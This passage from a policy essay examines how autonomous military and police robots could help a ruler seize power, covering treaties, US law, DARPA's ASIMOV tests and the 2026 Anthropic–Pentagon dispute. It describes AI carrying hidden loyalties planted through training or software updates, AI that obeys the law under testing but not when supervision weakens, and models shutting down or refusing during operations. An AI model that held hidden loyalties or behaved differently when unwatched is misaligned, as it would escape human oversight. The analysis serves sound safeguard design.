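Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about the reverse, that the military will influence civilian research. They expect autonomous weapons to become central to national defence, possibly within five to ten years of 2024. Governments would then treat AI and robotics as military secrets, and might restrict publication, refuse visas to foreign researchers and push universities into weapons projects. For example, they say the United States had already barred some Chinese researchers and blacklisted Chinese universities that worked on AI weapons.

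The paper argues that such restrictions would do great harm and fail anyway. Much of the software is public, and the skills are common. A robot also needs much less computing power than a chatbot. The autonomous V-Bat drone uses a small computer rated at 100 trillion operations a second, while American export rules at the time applied to chips rated at 4,800 trillion or more. A country that cannot buy the best chips could still build capable drones.

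This reasoning is convincing for drones and patrol robots, but weaker for other ways of seizing power. A plotter who wanted AI that could hack an army's systems or secretly pass a loyalty on to its successors would need far more computing power, and chip controls might slow him down. The argument also counts against the idea that defence agencies drive the danger. If any competent team can assemble an autonomous weapon from public software and cheap chips, closing DARPA would not stop such weapons from being built.

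Secrecy can also keep independent researchers from studying software to look for a hidden loyalty. If the best robotics researchers all held security clearances, fewer people outside the government would understand what its robots could do, and those who did would find it harder to warn the public. Simmons-Edler and colleagues separately warn that replacing ground troops with machines threatens representative government unless safeguards prevent tyrannical use, though most of their paper is about war and academic freedom.

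They think universities can accept some military money but should scrutinise it as they already scrutinise money from industry, for which many require ethics training and administrative oversight. They concede that a country might have to develop fully autonomous weapons if an aggressive power did so first and nothing else could deter it. A defence research agency would probably make the same argument for its own projects.

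### ASIMOV and the commander's intent

DARPA also pays people to study whether autonomous weapons can behave ethically. Its ASIMOV programme tries to create tests that measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a machine handles it. The programme does not build weapons. DARPA awarded contracts to seven organisations, including the weapons maker Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

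DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), planned two one-year phases. By the end of the second phase, a test should be able to score 95% of the situations it is given, and give the correct score 95% of the time when those situations change slightly. The tests must cover the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Advisers on ethics and law comment throughout.

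*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is one of the first published results. DARPA funded the work. Duality AI (2025), which supplied the simulator, names its partner Kitware as one of the ASIMOV teams. The researchers turned the five principles into 135 things that a computer can check. They then sent a simulated drone to search for military targets in 215 settings, with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances.

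The drone recognised soldiers, civilians and vehicles well and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test that measured only whether it found its targets. But it often marked targets close to bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier settings. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100. A drone's score is the difficulty of the easiest check it passed, and its confidence figure is the share of checks it passed. Suppose three checks have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30 with 100% confidence. A drone that fails only the easiest check scores 50 with 67% confidence. The second drone performed worse but has the higher score, so a minister who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that it was the better drone.

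For a robot force at home, the greater problem is that a machine could do well on such tests and still carry out a self-coup. DARPA calls adherence to the "commander's intent" a key part of ASIMOV. The programme also expects machines to follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force. These demands are usually compatible in a war, but if a commander intends to shut down parliament, carrying out that intent may be a crime. A robot that kept every legislator out of the building without injuring any bystanders could still score very highly for restraint.

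Researchers could use the same methods to add that case, giving a simulated robot conflicting orders from a president and a speaker and recording what it did. ASIMOV's second phase already includes commands that create dilemmas under the laws of war. But a simulation can't test everything. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that REBAR cannot measure whether a physical kill switch works or whether a robot resists tampering, and both would matter if a plotter tried to take control of the robot.

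### Does anyone check for misuse at home?

No defence research agency discussed here is known to require a review of how a future government might use a project against its own people. Secret reviews may exist, but they would do little to reassure the public.

DARPA has a process for ethical, legal and social concerns. In 2014 the National Academies recommended that agencies screen proposals, review the worrying ones, watch for new problems during the research, consult the public and check the process itself from time to time. DARPA told the Congressional Research Service that it had adopted a strategy informed by this advice and that the strategy was effective, based in part on positive feedback from ethics experts. This is weak evidence, and a list of projects that DARPA had changed or refused would be better.

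In its call for ASIMOV proposals, DARPA lists scientific merit as the first selection criterion, followed by relevance to the agency's mission, then cost and schedule. The criteria do not include possible misuse of the technology. This omission matters less for ASIMOV, which builds tests, than it would for a programme that reduces the number of people needed to control a swarm. In 2015, Arkin and Sukhatme asked what would happen if autonomous military systems ended up "in policing operations against domestic groups", and described this and other ethical concerns as unaddressed.

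The European Commission's guidance for its civilian research programme tells applicants to consider how others might misuse their results, and gives surveillance technology that could curtail human rights as an example. But applicants mostly assess their own proposals, and they have an interest in finding no serious problem.

The clearest American case is Total Information Awareness, a plan DARPA began after the attacks of September 2001 to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Members of Congress and civil liberties groups objected that the government could turn it on Americans. In 2003 Congress restricted the programme's funding and said that nobody should use it for intelligence or police work against Americans without consulting Congress or clearly following principles that protect civil liberties and privacy. Later that year it cut off most of the funding,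 although journalists reported in 2006 that parts of the research had continued at the National Security Agency.

Total Information Awareness was easy to recognise as a domestic danger because its purpose was to search personal data. Most robotics projects are harder to judge. A reviewer could reasonably have approved BigDog as a way to carry soldiers' packs, and the risk of misuse at home would have become clearer only when quiet, reliable versions went on sale. By then DARPA was no longer paying for the work, so its ethics process no longer applied.

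## What do existing laws and treaties forbid?

A president who sent patrol robots to shut down a parliament would probably break many laws, but few of them mention robots. Most are ordinary laws against unlawful killing, false imprisonment and the seizure of power, which have worked partly because soldiers and police feared prosecution. Government rules on autonomous weapons mainly cover their use in war, and rules on police robots mainly cover their purchase.

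### The gap between war and policing

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty is a poor tool against domestic repression because Article 1, as amended in 2001, excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The original article covered wars between states, occupations and some wars of national liberation. The members extended it to civil wars because there were so many serious conflicts inside states, according to UN News' *Countries extend treaty on conventional weapons to cover internal wars* (2001).

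The treaty would therefore not apply to a robot clearing protesters from the square outside a parliament. It would apply if the protesters formed an armed organisation and fought the army for months, because that would be an armed conflict. Lawyers judge whether violence is an armed conflict by how intense it is and how well organised the two sides are, even if a government calls heavy fighting a riot to escape the treaty.

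States also have to accept the 2001 extension separately. Algeria did so only in 2015 and Afghanistan in 2017, according to a Dutch government database, Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*. For members that have not accepted the extension, the treaty does not cover civil wars.

A new protocol on autonomous weapons could close the gap by covering policing, if the negotiators agreed. Article 1 allows members to set a separate scope for any protocol adopted since 2002. Some arms treaties already apply in peacetime. For example, members of the 1997 mine ban promise not to use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances.

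The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against riots at home. Dropping tear gas from a drone into an enemy trench is therefore illegal, but dropping it on a demonstration may be legal. If negotiators copied that exception into a treaty on autonomous weapons, foreign soldiers would have more protection from those weapons than a government's own citizens would.

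### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. A group of government experts had already set out "elements for an instrument". In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urged governments to spend one year turning these elements into a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported that around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

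The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so the members have not promised a treaty or binding rules.

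Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark complained that states had only agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

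Policing seems likely to remain outside these talks. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit or regulate under international humanitarian law, the law of war. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. Such a ban would do more against repression than a rule about accuracy, because a robot clearing a square of protesters has to target people. But it would help only if it also applied in peacetime.

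The UN General Assembly offers another route to a treaty, since no single country can block a vote there. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to two days of talks the following May. Officials from 96 countries attended and discussed killing by machines in policing as well as war, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty made this way could go ahead without Russia or the United States, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and a ruler who wanted robots for repression could stay out.

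Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would still allow a ruler to use remotely operated riot robots, as well as unarmed robots that block doors or follow suspects.

### Human-rights rules on police force

Human-rights law applies in peace as well as in war, so it covers much of what the laws of war do not. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary killing. Governments may not suspend that rule even in an emergency.

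The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms set out when and how police may use force. Officers should try other means first, use no more force than they need and normally give a warning before they shoot. They may shoot to kill only when they cannot otherwise protect life. Political instability does not excuse breaking these rules. The principles are not binding, but courts and UN bodies often rely on them.

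Tokson's view that police robots should never use deadly force to protect themselves fits these rules. A crowd that smashes a patrol robot is damaging property, and police may not kill people just to protect property.

The principles also forbid governments to punish officers for refusing to use force in ways that the principles prohibit. An officer who knowingly carries out a manifestly unlawful order cannot use the order as a defence if he had a reasonable chance to refuse. Both rules limit rulers by encouraging officers to refuse such orders. They lose this effect as machines replace officers, because protection from dismissal and the threat of trial do not influence a robot's actions.

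Christof Heyns applied human-rights law to autonomous weapons while he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In a 2013 report, he called on states to stop building and using such weapons until they had agreed on rules, and he warned that governments could turn them on domestic opponents. He turned to policing in a 2016 article in *Human Rights Quarterly*. Police may kill only to stop a particular person who threatens life, so somebody has to judge what that person is about to do, and Heyns doubted that a machine could. He also argued that letting a machine decide whether a person lives or dies violates human dignity, even if the machine is accurate.

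Human Rights Watch made a similar case in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014). It argued that a robot could not reliably tell whether force was necessary or how much would be proportionate, and could not calm a frightened person as a police officer sometimes can. It also expected victims' families to struggle to obtain justice, because the commander might not have chosen the target and the programmer might not have foreseen the killing.

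The arguments about judgement will weaken if machines improve. The argument about dignity would still hold, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that expects robots to save lives. Neither kind of argument fully addresses a self-coup, because a robot could judge every threat correctly and keep every legislator out of parliament without hurting anyone. Other human rights, such as those to liberty and peaceful assembly, matter more in that case.

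The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, has stated the clearest rule against armed robots at protests. In 2020 it concluded that police at an assembly must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. That would rule out the patrol robot outside parliament if it carried a gun and acted alone, but not if an officer were at the controls. Courts give weight to the committee's interpretations, but governments are not legally bound by them.

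Many of the countries that matter most have weak obligations, or none, under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Singapore and Saudi Arabia have not joined. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts.

Enforcement is stronger in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against 46 countries. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), the court considered the death of a schoolboy after security forces fired from an armoured vehicle during a demonstration. The forces apparently had no shields, water cannon or tear gas, which the court found unacceptable. A government that bought robots with machine guns but nothing less deadly could lose on the same grounds. However, the judgment came seven years after the boy died, and a self-coup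 may succeed within days.

A ruler can also face trial personally. The International Criminal Court does not recognise immunity for heads of state, and a widespread or systematic attack on civilians can be a crime against humanity even in peacetime. In March 2025, almost three years after Rodrigo Duterte left office as president, the Philippines handed him over to face charges over killings in his campaign against drugs. The court depends on governments to make arrests, and China, Russia and the United States are not members.

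### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). It binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to city police or the Border Patrol. It covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, including a military robot armed with tear gas, but it does not cover unarmed machines. No clause deals specifically with use inside the United States.

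The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon has not defined an appropriate level or named anyone to decide it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said that it prohibited no particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023).

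The directive relies on reviews instead of bans. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. A modified weapon needs a new review if its mission, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. A battlefield robot adapted to guard an American legislature would probably need one.

Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this senior review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The president appoints the reviewers and can dismiss any who object.

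The reviews are better suited to preventing hacking than misuse by a president. Officials must check that a weapon resists tampering and interference by unauthorised people. They must also try to prevent "unintended" attacks, which the directive defines mainly as force against people whom commanders or operators did not mean to target. A commander's deliberate use of robots against legislators would not fit that definition. However, Pentagon lawyers must check each weapon against domestic law, so they could object if the illegal purpose was obvious in advance.

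The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 adds no firm limit. It anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but supplies none. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. Only the 2018 edition is public, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the new one covers domestic operations.

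### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as the succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".

The word "lawful" matters because a president who tries to stay in office illegally has no lawful objective. But he would claim to have one, such as protecting parliament from a mob, and the memorandum does not establish who would judge that claim. It also does not specify what a machine should do when the objective is lawful but the order is not. The definition would therefore not resolve the earlier case of conflicting orders outside parliament.

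The memorandum also reduces suppliers' power over the government. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would make it harder for a company executive to add a secret loyalty through a software update, but it would also stop a company from switching off robots that a president was using illegally. Agencies must normally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, which strengthens the government's position in disputes like the one with Anthropic.

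Trump's order forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A president can also withdraw or rewrite such an order without asking Congress. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the order's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

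As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no known public report of an updated directive. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and Vincent did not mention it in her December report on the new robotics command. The Pentagon may have issued it without an announcement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that officials have disclosed little about how they apply the existing directive or to which weapons.

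Soon after Trump ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive, but the 2023 text does not require this.

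Congress could make the review process harder to change by writing it into law, as a Senate committee proposed in June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's bill would also require records of how weapons select targets. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

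### Troops and machines on American streets

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the army to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Congress has since extended the Act to the other main services. The Act does not cover the National Guard under a governor's command or civilian agencies such as the Border Patrol. A president could therefore avoid it by giving the robots to a civilian agency.

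The Act applies to "any part of the Army" and does not mention machines. A robot driven by soldiers is plainly part of the army, and a court would probably treat an autonomous army robot the same way. But related laws distinguish equipment from people. The defence secretary may lend military equipment to the police, but must issue regulations that bar soldiers from taking a direct part in searches and arrests unless another law permits it. Congress made this distinction in 1981, when a borrowed vehicle needed a driver. An autonomous robot does not, so lending one to the police could come much closer to lending them a soldier.

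The wording of older laws might also leave out robots. A law dating from 1865 makes it a crime for a federal official to station "troops or armed men" at a polling place, except to repel armed enemies of the United States. The government could argue that robots are neither troops nor men in the ordinary sense of those words. A judge might reject that argument, but courts often read criminal laws narrowly, and the government would only need to delay a ruling until voting ended.

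The Insurrection Act is a large exception to the ban on military policing. A president may send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or without the state's consent if he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. One section allows him to act through the armed forces "or by any other means", which is broad enough to include robots. He must first order the people involved to disperse, but he does not need Congress's approval, and the Act sets no time limit on the deployment. President George H. W. Bush used it during the Los Angeles riots of 1992, at the governor's request.

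Courts give U.S. presidents much freedom to decide when to call out troops at home. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Later judges have been willing to examine what troops do once they arrive.

President Trump's use of troops in American cities has tested some of these limits. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that his administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops for police work in Los Angeles, but an appeals court quickly put the ruling on hold. That December the Supreme Court declined to let him deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a legal challenge continued. Trump had not invoked the Insurrection Act in either case, so neither decision settles what he could do under it.

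These laws restrain a president mainly through the people below him. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A president can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes. But an officer who receives an order that may be illegal cannot be certain of a pardon, and may hesitate for fear of prosecution. If machines replace most of the officers and soldiers who would carry out the order, far fewer people will have that reason to refuse.

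### Police robots in California and the European Union

California's Assembly Bill 481, passed in 2021, requires local police to get approval from an elected body, usually the city council, before they buy or use military equipment, but it does not ban any machine. The equipment covered includes remotely piloted ground and air vehicles. Police must also publish a policy for using the equipment and report on it every year.

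This process made public San Francisco's proposal to let police use robots to kill. In late November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to allow this when lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work. Only a few senior officers could approve such a killing. The board reversed its decision a week later. The law required neither decision, and a future board could vote to allow the practice.

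North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but allowed less-lethal ones. State and local rules like this do not bind the federal government. They may still make it harder for a president to take over the police, because he would need many separate cities and states to cooperate before he could use their robots. In a country with one national police force, a single ministry could decide to use the robots.

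The European Union regulates some police uses of AI, but its AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who owns it, so the Act applies if a government uses a military system for law enforcement, even temporarily. A government could still try to avoid the Act by calling a protest a threat to national security.

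The Act's strictest limits on police concern identifying people. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as preventing an imminent terrorist attack or finding a suspect in a serious crime. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and request it within 24 hours. These rules would make it harder for police to use cameras to find protesters before a demonstration, as Moscow's police did. But the Act does not ban armed police robots or regulate when a robot may use force.

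The Californian and European rules would therefore cover different technologies. A remotely driven robot with a gun and no AI falls under the Californian law but not the AI Act. The AI Act may cover facial-recognition software for ordinary street cameras, which is not on California's list of military equipment.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover domestic use? | Does it limit a head of state? | Who enforces it? |
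|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Member states | Civil wars, for members that accepted the 2001 change, but not riots | Only through the state's duties | Member states |
| Possible instrument on autonomous weapons, due by 2028 | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| International covenant and UN principles on police force | States that joined the covenant; the principles are not binding | Yes | Through the state's duties, even in emergencies | National courts; the Human Rights Committee can criticise but not compel |
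| European Convention on Human Rights | 46 states | Yes | Through the state's duties | National courts and the European Court of Human Rights |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | Individuals, mainly in member states | Yes, for crimes such as widespread or systematic attacks on civilians | Yes, personally | The court, if governments make the arrests |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | The US Defense Department | No specific rule, but lawyers must check domestic law | No; his administration can change it | Pentagon officials |
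| April 2026 targeting doctrine | US commanders | Unknown, because the text is unpublished | No | The military chain of command |
| June 2026 memorandum | US national security agencies | Yes, on surveillance and free speech | No; he can withdraw it | Agency heads; nobody can sue under it |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Anyone who uses the main US armed services to enforce the law | Yes | Weakly, because of immunity and pardons | Federal prosecutors and courts |
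| Insurrection Act | The president and the forces he sends | Yes; it permits military use | Very little | Courts, to a limited extent |
| California's Assembly Bill 481 | Local police in California | Yes | No | Elected local bodies and courts |
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Policing, but not purely military or national security uses | Only through limits on public bodies | National regulators and courts |

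## Which further safeguards could stop a robot force serving one ruler?

Existing laws restrain a ruler less as machines replace people who fear prosecution. New safeguards could change how the machines behave, who may command them, or who builds and buys them. Each has some military drawback, and somebody has the power to remove each one. A president attempting a self-coup could cancel a rule that takes only an afternoon to undo, so a safeguard is much more useful if removing it takes long enough, say a month, for legislators and judges to respond.

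### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They define an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. They think this refusal matters most in government and other high-stakes settings. The agents would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would place duties on the agents directly, without giving them the full rights of a person.

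O'Keefe and colleagues think AI can now read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code one rule at a time, as older proposals assumed. Developers could therefore train a patrol robot's software to check an order against the law before carrying it out. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government entrusts AI agents with any power, it should verify that they obey the law even when told to break it.

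Someone still has to choose and interpret the laws. In an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe left the choice to people, who would give the machine a defined set of rules. The machine would interpret those rules as a lawyer would, as if they applied to it as they do to a human. A court could later correct a bad interpretation, but the correction might come too late.

O'Keefe also said, in the discussion under *Law-Following AI 1*, that the machines need not follow every law. A short list of laws could help in the earlier example, where a president and a speaker give the robots opposite orders. If the designers forbade the robots from ever keeping a member of parliament out of the building, the robots would not have to decide whether parliament's disputed vote was valid. This rule would occasionally give a bad result, for instance if a member arrived with a bomb, so parliament would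 need some human guards of its own.

A president could remove this safeguard by having engineers install different software. Designers could slow him down by making the robots accept only updates digitally signed by both the army and an office answering to parliament. In a war, though, slow approval would delay urgent software repairs. An enemy who learned what makes the robots refuse orders could also try to trick them into refusing.

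In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that legal duties for machines are workable but doubts that developers can make obedience to the law last. An AI system might follow the law during testing and stop when supervision weakens. Better testing may reduce that problem, but it cannot help when the law is bad. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The police had already arrested many Communist members, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the hall during the vote. A robot that checked only whether the act had passed, and not how, would have obeyed Hitler's new laws.

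### Dividing command

Forethought recommends a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A country could split its robots among several commanders and require more than one official to approve any domestic use of them.

It is hard to say how many robots a coup would need. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a tenth of the robots could seize the capital while the rest did nothing, a country that split its robots into ten equal commands would have ten people able to stage a coup.

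Splitting the robots among generals also does little to restrain a president who commands all the generals. American nuclear forces have the same weakness. At least two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch. Protection against a self-coup requires that the use of the robots be approved by somebody the president cannot dismiss, such as the speaker of parliament.

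Suppose each of three officials has an independent 20% chance of approving an unlawful order. A plotter who needs one particular official's approval succeeds 20% of the time. If he needs any two of the three, his chance is about 10%, and if he needs all three, it is 0.8%. But if each official also has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency, all three will be available only 73% of the time, and at least two will be available 97% of the time. Requiring two approvals is therefore much more practical than requiring three, but much less safe. If the president appointed all three officials, their decisions would not be independent, and he would have a higher chance of getting an unlawful order approved.

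Requiring these approvals before the army could answer a foreign attack would severely hamper it, so the rule should apply only to domestic deployments. A president might try to abolish the rule by emergency decree. That would be harder if the robots' software enforced it and parliament's staff held one of the digital keys, though he could still arrest the staff and take the key.

The greatest danger is that each side in a constitutional dispute would control some of the robots and use them to fight the other. Erica De Bruin found that dividing security forces can make a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. A country that fears a military coup more than a self-coup might reasonably prefer a single command.

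### Several suppliers and outside audits

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent companies. If one company's chief executive secretly made its robots loyal to him, the other companies' robots could still resist him. Auditors would examine each company's AI models, training data and training code. Each company would also need security strong enough to stop its senior executives from tampering with the models.

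Using several robot designs is expensive. Suppose each design costs $1 billion to develop, and the army wants 20,000 robots at $50,000 each. The total would be $2 billion with one design and $6 billion with five. The army would also have to stock five sets of spare parts and train mechanics on all five designs.

A defence minister can end this arrangement without changing any law by giving the next large order to one company, or by continuing to buy from five companies but making every robot run the same control software. The audits also depend on the minister if he appoints the auditors or decides what they may see.

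Even with five honest suppliers and competent auditors, a government could openly order robots that put the president's commands above the law, and receive five different designs that all did so. Only a company that refused the order would be an obstacle, and in 2026 the American government showed how it might treat such a company.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical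 means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, concerning lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

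On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each exclusion in a separate court.

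Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company did not fit the law's description of an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a proper hearing beforehand. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and relied mainly on a lack of trust. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal decision, the Pentagon's negotiator had written to Amodei that "we are very close here". But she also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and her ruling did not oblige the government to accept Anthropic's two limits.

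The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other exclusion on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at malicious acts. The majority answered that whether the law applies depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted that training as manipulation. It accepted that the company had "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

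The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation.

The two courts applied different laws, but they also read some of the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. Lin discussed one such case, in which a federal health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin found that an Anthropic executive raised a question about the operation with another supplier, but that Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection.

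On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a narrower meaning. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors must keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the exclusion covers, despite the ruling in California.

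The September ruling could also affect robots that refuse unlawful orders. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, a government might exclude a company for building robots that would refuse to close parliament. The government would have to state in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but in Anthropic's case the court readily accepted the Pentagon's judgement on both points. So an American company may be unable to sell law-following robots to the military unless the government wants them.

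### Should a company be able to refuse?

Companies often know better than their customers how their AI fails, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested partly on its own tests of Claude. A company's refusal can also restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers, because the ruler again needs the cooperation of people who can say no. Refusing can also alert the public, and far fewer people would have known that the Pentagon wanted to remove these limits if Anthropic had not refused.

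An agreement to allow "all lawful uses" also protects people only as far as the law does. If the law allows a government to buy millions of location records and have AI search them for protest organisers, a supplier that accepts every lawful use has agreed to help with that search.

However, voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and the companies' own leaders could attempt a coup. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the point more calmly. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026),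 Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

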